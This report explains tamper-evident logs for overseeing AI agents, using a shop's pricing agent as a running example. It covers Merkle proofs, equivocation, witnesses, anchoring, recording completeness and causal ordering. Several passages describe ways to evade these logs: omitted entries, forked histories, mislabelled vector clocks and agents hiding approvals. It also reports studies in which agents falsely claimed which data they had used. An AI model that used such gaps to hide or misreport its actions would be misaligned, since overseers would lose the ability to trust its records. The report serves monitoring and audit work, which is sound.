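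Suppose the overseer saved the root when the log had six entries and now receives the root for eight. The logger supplies three hashes: abcd, ef and gh. The overseer uses them to rebuild both roots:

- Old root = H(1 ‖ abcd ‖ ef)
- New root = H(1 ‖ abcd ‖ H(1 ‖ ef ‖ gh))

If both results match, the two logs share abcd and ef, which cover entries 1 to 6, and the newer log adds only gh, which covers entries 7 and 8. If someone changed entry 2 between the two dates, the new tree would contain a different abcd. No single value of abcd could then produce both roots, so the logger could not supply a valid proof. A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the longest inclusion proof, so a log of 10,000 entries needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

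A consistency proof protects only the entries that an earlier saved root covers. Suppose the overseer saves a root after 100 entries and another after 200. If someone changes entry 150 before the log reaches 200, the two saved roots are still consistent. To detect the change, the overseer needs a root saved after entry 150 was written but before it was changed. Saving roots more often shortens the time that new entries are unprotected, and anchoring the roots keeps the logger from replacing the saved copies.

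Agent developers have begun to use these trees. *Right to History* (2026) uses them to log agents' actions at the operating-system level, and *Agent Flight Recorder* combines them with a hash-chained record of tool use.

### Crosby and Wallach's measurements

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced the tree that Laurie and colleagues' design closely follows. Unlike Schneier and Kelsey, who trusted the logging machine until an attacker took it over, Crosby and Wallach never trust the logger. Whoever submits an event receives a signed root of the tree and passes it to auditors, who demand proofs from the logger.

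To test the design, the researchers collected four million events from 13 of their department's servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times, which produced a log of 80 million events. They ran the logger on one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding events and signing every root | 1,750 per second |
| Adding events with the signing moved to other hardware | 10,500 per second |
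| Average inclusion proof for a random event | 3,100 bytes |
| Equivalent proof from a hash chain | About 800 MB |
| Producing inclusion proofs for the newest 5 million events | 8,600 per second |
| Producing inclusion proofs for events anywhere in the log | 32 per second |
| Consistency proof | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes |
| Storage | 14.0 GB of events and 13.6 GB for the tree |

The proofs are larger than the minimum in the earlier table, partly because each one also includes a path to the newest event and 20 bytes of searchable labels with each hash. The rate fell from 8,600 proofs per second to 32 because the older parts of the log did not fit in memory and had to be read from disk. Signing took 83% of the processing time for each new event. The logger can reduce this time by signing one root for several events, and Crosby and Wallach estimated about 17,000 events per second with one signature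 for every 16 roots.

Even the slowest of these insertion rates is ample for the shop. At 1,750 events per second, the logger could handle 151 million a day, enough for about 30,000 agents that each make 5,000 price changes a day. The measurements used hardware and a hash algorithm, SHA-1, that are both long out of date. SHA-256 would add 12 bytes to each hash, but the proofs would still grow slowly.

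The proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the events that root covers. Auditors can save effort by checking a random sample of roots, which works well against repeated tampering. If an auditor checks 5% of roots, the chance of missing all of 100 tampered ones is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, but if only one root was tampered with, the chance of missing it is 95%. An overseer worried about one serious alteration among thousands of entries therefore cannot rely on checking a small random sample.

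Auditors can use the labels in the tree to search it. Suppose the shop labels each price entry with the percentage cut, and every hash in the tree also covers the largest cut below it. An auditor who asks for all cuts above 10% can skip any branch whose largest cut is 10% or less, and can verify that the logger's answer includes every matching entry. This works only if the labels are correct, and it covers only entries that reached the log.

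The same labels let a logger delete old entries without being able to hide the deletion of entries it must keep. The auditors first agree which entries those are. For each branch it deletes, the logger keeps the top hash and label, which show that the branch contained none of them. In a test on the original four million events, Crosby and Wallach kept the events from one server and deleted the other 98.08%, which allowed the logger to discard 95.1% of the tree.

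Personal data needs a different kind of deletion, one that removes the contents but keeps the record that the action happened. The hashes in *aiAuthZ* cover a digest of an entry's contents and the decision made about it, but not the encrypted contents themselves. The operator can therefore erase the contents without breaking the chain, and the log records the erasure as a new entry.

### False alarms from new record formats

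A failed hash check shows that the verifier did not reproduce the original hash. Tampering can cause this, but so can a software update. Suppose the shop's logger hashes two fields, the item and its price. Months later, developers add a currency field, and the updated verifier includes it in the hash for every entry, filling in "GBP" for the old entries that lack it. All the old entries then fail the check, although nobody has altered them.

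The maintainer of *waxseal* describes a production system in which every historical entry failed verification after developers added to the set of hashed fields without recording a new format version. In a second incident, in August 2026, a release of the agent-memory tool beads accidentally included a change to its database format. When users returned to the previous version, it would not open the database, because the format was now at version 65 and the program recognized versions only up to 53. According to the maintainer, the only way around the error was to disable the safety check.

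Recalculating the old hashes in the new format would stop the warning, but the log would no longer match any hash saved elsewhere. A dishonest keeper would make the same change to hide an altered entry. If an operator did this after every update, overseers would also learn to ignore the mismatches that are meant to reveal tampering.

A record can produce different bytes even when its fields stay the same. *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical*, from the documentation of the widely used data format Protobuf, warns that this can happen after a change to the schema, the application, the build settings or the Protobuf library. It recommends against general-purpose hashing of such records and says developers should instead write a function that names each field to include in the hash.

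Writing records in a fixed format removes some of this variation. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) sets rules for JSON, a common text format for structured data. A program that follows them removes optional spaces, sorts the fields by name and writes each number in one standard way, so 16.50 and 16.5 give the same hash. The rules leave text values unchanged, so developers who store prices as text to avoid rounding errors still have to decide how many decimals to write. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal for a standard agent log format, applies these rules when computing the hash that links each record to the one before.

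Even with fixed serialization, each entry needs to record the format in which the logger wrote it, and the verifier needs to keep the rules for old formats. Otherwise, if the verifier adds a field that the original hash did not cover, the hashes will not match even when nobody has altered the entry. In *waxseal*, the format version is a hash of the list of fields, so adding a field automatically changes the version. The chain also covers only a small fixed header, which includes a hash of the entry's contents as stored, so developers can rearrange the contents of future entries without affecting how the verifier checks old ones.

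When *waxseal* does not recognize an entry's format, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" rather than broken. This avoids a false accusation of tampering, but the entry could still be forged, because a forged entry can also carry an unfamiliar version label. The overseer should therefore find the software version that wrote the entry and run the check again.

Simultaneous writes can also cause a false alarm. If two parts of an agent's harness both read the last hash before either adds an entry, their entries link to the same predecessor, and the chain breaks without any tampering. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, avoids this by queuing all new entries and adding them one at a time.

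## What if the log's keeper omits events or shows different histories?

The checks on a tamper-evident log work only if the log contains the relevant events and everyone reads the same log. The log's keeper, usually the organisation that runs the agent, can break both conditions without altering any past entry. It can leave out an action, or it can equivocate, which means showing different versions of the log to different people.

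### Two valid price histories

Take the case in which the shop's agent set the price of 16.50 before the manager lowered the reference price to 18.00, which made the price a breach. An online marketplace that lists the shop's goods received the new price at once, so it would notice a log that put the approval first. An outside auditor was not watching. The keeper can give each of them a history that fits what they already know:

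| Entry | Marketplace's copy | Hash | Auditor's copy | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price 19.50 | a41c | Price 19.50 | a41c |
| 2 | Price 16.50 | 7be2 | Reference lowered to 18.00 | 6d17 |
| 3 | Reference lowered to 18.00 | 90ce | Price 16.50 | f2b8 |

Each entry in both copies contains the correct hash of the entry before it, so both copies pass every hash-chain check. The keeper holds the signing key, so it can sign both. If it keeps extending the two copies separately, it can also give each reader valid Merkle proofs. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes the same attack on a log of software updates, in which only the victim sees a version containing a backdoored update.

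The two readers can discover the fork by comparing their latest hashes. For a log of three entries, the marketplace has 90ce and the auditor has f2b8. If the keeper signed both, the signatures also prove that the keeper is responsible, because an honest keeper never signs two different hashes for the same length of log. Researchers call this exchange of hashes gossip. In practice, the auditor may not know that the marketplace has a copy to compare.

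### SUNDR and fork consistency

*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes a network file system that limits what a dishonest server can do to its users' files. In the simplest version of the protocol, the server keeps a list of every read and write. Each user signs every operation they perform together with the entire history before it, and their software checks that their own previous operation is still in that history.

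Suppose the manager and the agent share such a file system, and the server hides one of the manager's price-rule changes from the agent. The manager has signed a history that includes the change, and the agent then signs one that lacks it, so neither history extends the other. The manager's software will reject any later history without the hidden change, and the agent's software will reject any without the agent's own last operation. To avoid detection, the server must never show either one the other's later operations. Li and colleagues call this property fork consistency.

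Signing complete histories would use far too much bandwidth, so the working system signs a summary with a version number for each user. For two summaries x and y, x ≤ y if x[p] ≤ y[p] for every user p. When the server is honest, any two summaries can be put in order this way. The hidden change makes that impossible:

| Signed operation | Manager's version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Last operation both have seen | 2 | 1 |
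| Manager's hidden change | 3 | 1 |
| Agent's next operation | 2 | 2 |

The manager's version is higher in the second row and the agent's is higher in the third, so neither summary can come before the other. Any user who receives both knows that the server has forked the history.

The server can still deceive an agent undetected if the manager makes a change and then goes offline. The server can discard the change, and an agent that never hears from the manager cannot know that anything is missing. Li and colleagues suggest limiting such deception with a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that any split in the histories they are shown began within the past five seconds. An overseer could do the same with an agent's log by having an outside program add a numbered entry every few seconds.

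The guarantee also depends on keeping the users' keys secret from the server. A server that obtains the manager's signing key can change any file the manager is allowed to write.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency has applied these ideas on the public internet since 2013. Hundreds of organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates that link a website's name to its encryption key. If one of them is dishonest or hacked, an attacker can get a certificate for somebody else's site and impersonate it. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes how public logs help to expose this:

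1. The authority submits the planned certificate to logs run by different operators.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, typically up to 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that has too few timestamps. The major browsers require at least two.
5. Monitors download the logs and alert website owners to certificates issued in their names.

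The logs have already exposed certificates that the authority Symantec should not have issued.

Step 4 discourages omission because an authority that skips the logs gets a certificate that browsers will not accept. The rule works because the browsers that enforce it gain nothing from a hidden certificate. An agent's operator could copy this by having the shop's database refuse any price change without a signed promise from the recorder.

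But a dishonest log operator can issue the timestamp that promises to log a certificate and then never add the certificate, or add it only to a version of the log that the monitors don't see. Treitz used Tamarin to find out whether the system could still identify those responsible. Tamarin is a program that looks for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist within a model. Each result below assumes an honest monitor that knows which certificates are genuine.

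| Design | Identifies the authority behind a false certificate | Identifies a dishonest log |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | Only if the logs are honest | No |
| Browsers also send log roots to a monitor | Only if the logs are honest | Yes |
| Browsers also send certificates and their timestamps to a monitor | Yes | Yes |

Sending roots is not enough to catch the authority because a root is only a hash. The monitor can prove that the log showed two histories, but it cannot tell whether anything was wrong with the hidden certificate, which it does not have. Similarly, two overseers who compare hashes from an agent's log could prove that the keeper showed them different histories, but they would need the entries themselves to find out what the agent did.

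Current browsers do only part of this checking. Treitz found none that requests proof that a log contains a certificate, because this would slow browsing and reveal to the log which sites a person visits. Chrome sends a random selection of certificates to a monitor at Google, but only for users who have opted in. This sampling, like random checks of log roots, is likely to catch repeated misuse but can easily miss a single false certificate. Users of browsers without such audits must trust that no two of the seven or eight approved log operators will collude against them.

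The checks that do exist take continuous work. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) reports that Chrome's monitor tests whether logs are available, include the certificates their operators promised to add and keep their trees consistent, and that engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. Operators are also getting less time to fulfil those promises. Google Chrome's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* requires logs of a newer design to add certificates within a minute. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs in February 2026 and write only to the newer kind.

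Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, but an authority can still issue one for software that never checks whether certificates are logged. Chrome has also extended the duty to log. DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority, told customers that Chrome's rules require authorities to log every website certificate by 15 June 2026, and that it would log its own test certificates too.

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often do only some of the necessary checks and then assume the log is fully verified. This is more dangerous for a private agent log. Browser makers and website owners have their own reasons to watch certificate logs, but a shop's price log may have only one auditor who visits once a year.

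### Witnesses, timestamps and anchors

When a log has too few readers to compare roots, witnesses can check it instead. A witness signs a new root only if it extends the last root the witness accepted from that log. Readers ignore any root without enough witness signatures. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) points out that this prevents forks, whereas gossip finds them afterwards, and that the witnesses don't need to communicate with each other. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) added witness signatures to Google's certificate log software. Because the signatures come with the root, they protect a reader even when an attacker has cut that reader off from everyone else.

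How well witnesses protect against conflicting histories depends on how many signatures readers require. Suppose a log has five witnesses and each reader requires two signatures. The keeper can show one history to the marketplace and two witnesses, and another to the auditor and two other witnesses. Every witness can honestly sign what it sees. If readers require four signatures, two conflicting roots need eight signatures between them, so at least three of the five witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. But readers then can't accept any new root if two witnesses go offline.

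Google's TrustFabric team runs witnesses that follow a shared specification, but Transparency.dev warns that those labelled "dev" are for testing and nobody should rely on them.

Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft proposal for an internet standard, adapts witnessing to private logs that may gain thousands of records a day. The entries stay with the operator. Only a small signed checkpoint goes to the witnesses, with the log's size, a hash commitment to its contents and the same two values from the previous checkpoint. The draft sets several conditions for an operator that publishes checkpoints:

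- The operator declares the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so a late one is itself a warning.
- A witness that receives a checkpoint inconsistent with the last one it accepted must refuse to sign, and must treat the mismatch as evidence of alteration.
- A witness that the operator runs counts only as a copy of the log.
- The operator may not claim witnessed status for entries added since the last witnessed checkpoint.

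If the shop sent a checkpoint every minute, the keeper would have about a minute, plus the witness's delay, to backdate an entry.

A timestamping service offers less. It signs a hash together with the current time, and Brömme lists the standard form, RFC 3161, among the alternatives to blockchain anchoring. But the service doesn't need to compare the hash with earlier ones from the same log. The shop's keeper could get both 90ce and f2b8 timestamped on the same afternoon and later give each reader the matching certificate. The timestamps would stop the keeper from inventing the auditor's version a month later, but not from preparing it that day. Mih says a witness that only timestamps checkpoints provides evidence of existence and time, but not of continuity.

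Anchoring to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, makes a fork harder to hide because everyone can read the same list of hashes. The keeper could still anchor two histories, but anyone could see both anchors. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the first anchor for each numbered batch of events is the valid one, and a later conflicting anchor is evidence of misconduct. Readers have to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the keeper, or the keeper could anchor the second history from a different account. They also need the log entries, because if the keeper loses or withholds them, the anchor proves only that some log existed.

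### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder's developers compared five configurations, each adding one feature to the one before. They edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, and forked the log at ten positions. The times are medians for recording one event.

| Configuration | Added feature | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected | Time per event (microseconds) |
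|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain text log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 |
| Schema | Fixed format for agent actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Chain | Hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 |
| Merkle | Merkle tree for every 100 events | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 |
| Full | Anchoring on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 |

As expected, the only changes the hash chain missed were those to the last event. The Merkle configuration caught these because it had already stored the hashes for that batch. This assumes the attacker does not tamper with the stored hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that detecting a log cut short after a takeover requires a copy on another machine.

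To test forks, the researchers recorded one history with anchors, then recorded a second through a separate recorder and compared its roots with the anchored ones. Every root after the fork differed. The other four configurations failed because a verifier that has only one branch needs an outside reference to compare it with. The result shows that this reference must be shared, but not that it must be a blockchain, because the researchers did not test witnesses, timestamping or any other alternative. They recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

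The full system took 47.6 microseconds per event, 27.3 more than the 20.3 for plain logging. (The paper's abstract describes all 48 microseconds as added time.) Either figure is negligible next to a tool call that takes even a hundredth of a second. But the delay is uneven. The system prepares an anchor at every hundredth event, and the 99th-percentile time was about 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the anchor over the network. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

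Most of the events came from a program that imitates an agent's tool calls. The only real agent data was 38 events from five coding runs. On those events, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. The detection rates come from a single run of the synthetic log.

Anchoring less often is cheaper but leaves recent events unprotected for longer. The researchers measured the computation for each anchor on a test network and projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events. They assumed one event per second, a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency and fixed transaction fees. A layer-2 network handles transactions more cheaply and settles them on the main Ethereum chain.

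| Events per anchor | Unprotected for up to | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | $689 | $0.23 |

The shop makes 5,000 price changes a day, or one every 17 seconds on average, so with batches of 100, a change could stay unprotected for up to 29 minutes. Anchoring every ten changes would reduce this to about three minutes and cost around $1.15 a day on the layer-2 network, or $3,440 on Ethereum itself. Batches would still fill slowly on a quiet night, which is a reason to anchor at fixed time intervals, as in Mih's proposal, rather than after a set number of events. Someone also has to notice if the operator stops anchoring.

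### Routing every action through one recorder

A log can pass all of these tests even if some actions never reached it. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the links between batches reveal a missing batch, but not an event that the recorder left out of a batch before sealing it. *Auditable Agents* proposes measuring these omissions with an Action Coverage Rate, based on whether the actions that matter under a policy appear in the record. A separate measure, Record Fidelity, captures whether each entry has enough detail to be useful. For example, an entry that records a database query without its text covers the action, but no one could reconstruct the query from it.

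The most direct way to prevent omissions is to make every action pass through a recorder that writes an entry before allowing it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this approach on Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. Oathpost saves its decision to disk before answering. If it cannot save the decision, it does not answer, and client software set to "fail closed" blocks the call.

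Shaw tested the service under 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network breaks and full storage, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. A separate program compared every request with the log and found that every delivered decision had a record, no decision was recorded twice, and every record had a matching request. For comparison, Shaw changed a setting so that the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. Over five runs with a crash, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received. Every hash chain still passed verification because the missing entries were the newest.

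The faults left the log with too many entries instead of too few. It contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that reached it after its two-second deadline. An "allow" entry therefore doesn't show that the agent went ahead.

Saving each decision before answering limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second while keeping 99% of responses within half a second. This is about five million a day, far more than the shop needs, but operators of a busier system might be tempted to save entries later. Shaw cites another prototype that handled 27,193 requests per second when it held records in memory and about 242 when it saved each one. Oathpost's default also favours availability. When the service is down, a call goes ahead unless the customer has chosen otherwise, and the client leaves a marker showing that the call wasn't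 checked.

### PunkGo's completeness argument

PunkGo, which Jing Zhang presents in *Right to History*, is a recorder for agents on personal computers. Its central program, the kernel, is the only component that can add to the log. The kernel handles each action in a fixed sequence:

1. Check that the agent has permission for this type of action on this target.
2. Calculate the action's cost in "energy", a budget that limits how much each agent can do.
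3. Reserve that amount.
4. Check the format of the submitted data.
5. Charge the budget.
6. Add the action to the log.
7. Return a receipt.

Zhang claims that the log has an entry for every action that passes the permission check and has enough energy, because an action cannot reach step 7 without passing through step 6. If an action needs a person's approval, the kernel logs the request and then either the completed action or the refusal. In a test with 20 actions, the log recorded all 15 that were within the agent's permissions.

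The other five were attempts to change targets outside the agent's permissions. As designed, the kernel rejected them and logged nothing, so an overseer reading the log would not learn that the agent had tried. Logging rejections is an optional extension. Zhang argues that attempts use energy, which limits repeated probing, but in the sequence above, the kernel rejects a forbidden action at step 1, before deducting any energy.

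A larger gap is that the kernel records actions without carrying them out. The agent runs a command itself, then submits a description with hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks the format of these hashes but not whether they match any real data, so the completeness argument covers only actions that agents submit. An agent with direct access to a file could change it without leaving an entry, or log a change it never made. Closing this gap would require removing the agent's direct access to files and tools, which Zhang leaves to the operator.

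PunkGo is fast enough for one person's agents. Each action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled about 400 actions per second. Producing a Merkle proof in a log of 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds, because the program first loads every hash in the log. It does similar work whenever it adds an entry, and Zhang found it impractical to test with 100,000 entries, a number the shop would reach in 20 days.

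Zhang's guarantees explicitly don't cover tampering by anyone with full administrative control of the machine, who could stop the kernel, edit the stored entries and rebuild the Merkle tree. On a personal computer, this is normally the owner. The log can help owners check their agents, but it can't by itself convince anyone else that the owner hasn't rewritten it. It also doesn't prevent its keeper from showing different histories to different people until someone publishes its roots or compares them elsewhere. PunkGo can export signed roots for this, but the published system doesn't anchor them.

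### Remote attestation

Remote attestation could reduce the need to trust the machine's owner. The recorder runs in a protected area of the processor, which the rest of the computer cannot normally read or change. The hardware hashes the recorder's code and signs the hash with a key the owner does not control. An overseer then compares this hash with that of a published version. If they match and the signature is valid, the machine is running the published recorder rather than one modified to skip entries.

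*Agent Flight Recorder* explains that with attestation, the overseer doesn't have to take the operator's word that nobody switched off the recording. But a stolen attestation key or a flaw in the protected area could still defeat the check. A genuine recorder also misses anything that bypasses it, so the shop would also need a database that accepts price changes only from the attested recorder, for example because only the recorder holds the password. Both *Agent Flight Recorder* and *Right to History* leave attestation to future work, so neither provides evidence of how well it works for agents.

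### Separate logs and sequence numbers

When an operator cannot force every action through one recorder, an overseer can compare the agent's log with one that the agent does not write. Zhao recommends matching the two in both directions. An action found only in the independent log was left out of the agent's, while an entry found only in the agent's log may describe something that failed or never happened. Auditors of company accounts likewise test whether all events were recorded (completeness) separately from whether the recorded events took place (occurrence).

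To make the comparison possible, both logs should record the same identifier for each action, along with the details that determine its effect, such as the item and the new price. The independent log should also record which program made the request. In Zhao's constructed email case, giving the agent its own account would have shown whether a person sent the unexplained fourth email.

The independent log must also cover every way the agent can act. The shop's database would reveal a price change missing from the keeper's log, but not a missing email to a supplier. If one administrator can edit both logs, their agreement is weak evidence. A signed receipt from an outside system is harder for the operator to fake.

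Checking sequence numbers takes less work, but how useful they are depends on what assigns them. Brömme proposes a gateway that numbers events as they pass. If the log then contains numbers 41, 42 and 44, event 43 is missing. But if the recorder numbers only the events it keeps, the log will show no gap even when events are missing. The shop's database could instead number each price update as it takes effect, before the recorder can drop it. Events missing from the end of the log would still leave no gap, so the overseer also needs to get the latest number directly from the database.

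Witnessed checkpoints can show that the entries between two positions are exactly those the operator committed to. According to Mih, they cannot show that the operator added every record or that it has no other log. An operator could therefore run one agent through a witnessed log and another through a private one. To rule this out, the overseer needs a source other than the operator's logs that lists every agent and account that can change the shop's prices.

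## In what order did the changes happen?

Even if every action reached a log, the overseer may have to merge records from several machines. Whether the shop's price of 16.50 was legitimate depends on whether the manager lowered the reference price before or after the agent acted. Sorting the merged records by timestamp shows which happened first only if the machines' clocks are accurate enough.

### Clock error

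An approval clock that runs three seconds fast can make a legitimate price look like a breach, as in the earlier example, and one that runs slow can hide a real breach. In both cases below, the harness's clock is accurate and the two events are two seconds apart.

| What happened | Approval system's clock | Recorded time of approval | Recorded time of price | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
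| Approval at 12:00:00, price at 12:00:02 | 3 seconds fast | 12:00:03 | 12:00:02 | Breach, although the price was legitimate |
| Price at 12:00:00, approval at 12:00:02 | 3 seconds slow | 11:59:59 | 12:00:00 | Legitimate, although the price was a breach |

Nobody tampered with either record, so every hash and signature verifies.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a 2026 design for systems of many agents, accounts for clock error by treating a timestamp t as an interval, [t − ε, t + ε], where ε is the largest likely error. It accepts an order based on time only if one interval ends before the other begins. With ε at three seconds, the intervals in the first row are 12:00:00 to 12:00:06 for the approval and 11:59:59 to 12:00:05 for the price. These overlap, so the timestamps don't show which came first. The recorded times would have to be more than six seconds apart to show the order.

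### Happened-before

Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without clocks. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), treats a system as a set of processes that send each other messages. A process is anything whose events form a single sequence, such as the approval system or one agent. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, in three cases:

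1. The same process performed a and then b.
2. a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt.
3. a → c and c → b for some other event c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Concurrent events can occur at different times, but neither could have affected the other. If the approval system sends the new reference price to the agent, which receives it and then sets the price to 16.50, the approval happened before the price change, whatever the clocks showed. If the agent set the price before the message arrived, the two events are concurrent, even if the manager had approved the new reference price a minute earlier.

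Lamport also described a logical clock, which is a counter instead of a timer. Each process increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value, so if a → b, then a has the lower number. But a lower number does not prove that a happened before b, because concurrent events can also get different numbers.

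*Agent Flight Recorder* also uses a single counter, which shows the order in which the recorder handled events. An optional tag marks events that ran at the same time, so an investigator does not mistake their recorded order for cause and effect.

No such method can account for messages sent outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request there. The system may give the second request a lower number than the first because it has no record of the call. The manager in the shop could likewise approve a price and then phone a colleague, who tells the agent to go ahead. Lamport suggests that the caller pass on the first request's number so that the second can get a higher one. In the shop, the colleague could include the approval's number in the instruction to the agent. The alternative is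 to synchronize the physical clocks closely enough that their error is smaller than the delay between such events.

### Vector clocks

A vector clock can distinguish concurrent events from ordered ones because it has a separate counter for each process. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the usual rules. A process adds one to its own counter at each event and sends all its counters with every message. The recipient compares them with its own and keeps the higher value for each process.

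In the shop example, each event has two counters, [manager, agent], which count only approvals and price changes. The full version also counts sending and receiving messages. The manager's second approval is [2,0], meaning two events by the manager and none by the agent. One event came before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower.

| Event | Vector clock | Relation to the second approval, [2,0] |
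|---|---|---|
| Manager's first approval | [1,0] | Before it |
| Agent's price change, after receiving both approvals | [2,1] | After it |
| Agent's price change, after receiving only the first | [1,1] | Concurrent with it |

In the last row, the manager's counter is lower than in [2,0] but the agent's is higher, so neither event came first. SUNDR's users make the same comparison to detect a forked history.

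If the first approval set the reference at 20.00 and the second lowered it to 18.00, an agent with the clock [1,1] chose 16.50 before it learned of the second approval, which would permit that price. This does not prove a breach, because the second approval may have reached the database before the price did. The vector clocks cannot show which arrived first, so the overseer needs the order in which the database applied the two changes.

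*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) applies vector clocks to agents. Every message between agents carries the sender's counters, one per process, and a monitor uses them to work out which earlier events each agent could have known about. With 16,384 processes and eight bytes per counter, the counters would add 131 kilobytes to each message. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a compressed, approximate clock with a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000 for that number of processes.

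Vector clocks also assume that every process reports its counters honestly. An agent that has received only the first approval can label its price change [2,1], as if it had acted on the second. The overseer therefore needs a state version that the agent did not write. The store that holds the data can provide one. In *Token Coherence* (2026), a central authority assigns each item a new version number whenever it accepts a change. These numbers are enough to order changes to one item, but dependencies between several items may still require vector clocks.

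A signed approval can also help show the order of changes. If the agent's price change has to include the manager's signature on the second approval, the agent cannot have prepared the change before the manager signed. But the agent can hide an approval it received, such as one that raised the price floor. To detect this, the overseer needs a record of what the approval system delivered.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) builds such a record for agents that share data. Its server logs every item each agent fetches, so it does not rely on agents to declare what they have read. When agents named the shared items they had used, a model judged 32% of the claims false, and a human annotator put the figure at 49%.

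The server's log also has gaps, because it records what an agent fetched but not what it used. Only 26.1% of the items that agents referred to in a given step were fetched in that step. Including everything fetched earlier in the session raised the figure to 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used. Because so many of those claims were false, Khan estimates that the log covered less than 70% of the data the agents actually used.

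### When is an old value normal?

An agent's trace may show that it read a reference price of 20.00 after the manager had changed it to 18.00. This could be a fabricated record, but it could also be an ordinary stale read. Many stores keep several copies of their data, and a copy that has not yet received the latest change will return the old value. Whether the store may do this depends on its consistency model, which defines the histories it permits:

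- **Linearizability.** Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability* (1990), require each operation to appear to take effect instantly, at some point between its request and its response. Once a write has finished, every later read must return that value or a newer one.
- **Serializability.** This model covers transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that belong together. The results must match some order in which the transactions ran one at a time, but that order need not match real time. Strict serializability adds the requirement that a transaction that finished before another began must also come first in the order.
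- **Eventual consistency.** Reads may return older values for a while, but if the writes stop, all the copies eventually agree.

Suppose the manager's change from 20.00 to 18.00 is the only write.

| What the agent read | Linearizable store | Serializable store | Eventually consistent store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.00, while the manager's write was in progress | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
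| 20.00, five seconds after the write finished | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| 18.00, then 20.00 in a later transaction | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| 17.00, which nobody wrote | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The serializable store permits the third row because the later transaction can come first in the equivalent order. *Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020), which describes a program for testing databases, notes that a serializable database could even answer every read-only transaction as if the database were still empty.

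An old value is therefore not a sign of forgery if the store's consistency model permits it. Even a value the model forbids may be the result of a database fault. Each record in the database Dgraph was supposed to be linearizable, but Kingsbury and Alvaro found a transaction that missed a write completed three seconds before the transaction began. An overseer should rule out this kind of fault before concluding that someone falsified the trace.

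Checking each database separately can also miss a problem. Herlihy and Wing prove that a system is linearizable if every object in it is, but the same is not true of serializability. Suppose the shop keeps prices in one database and reference prices in another. The manager's transaction changes the reference price and then reads the agent's new price, while the agent's transaction changes the price and then reads the manager's new reference price. The agent must come first in the price database's order and the manager must come first in the reference database's, so each database has a valid order but no single order fits both.

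### Consistent snapshots

Investigators face a similar difficulty when they copy several databases one after another. The copies can combine into a state that never existed, as in this example:

| Time | Event | Reference | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Investigator copies the reference database | **20.00** | 18.40 |
| 12:00:20 | Manager lowers the reference | 18.00 | 18.40 |
| 12:00:40 | Agent lowers the price | 18.00 | 16.50 |
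| 12:01:00 | Investigator copies the price database | 18.00 | **16.50** |

The investigator's copies, in bold, show a price of 16.50 with a reference of 20.00. That combination would be a breach, but the shop was never in that state.

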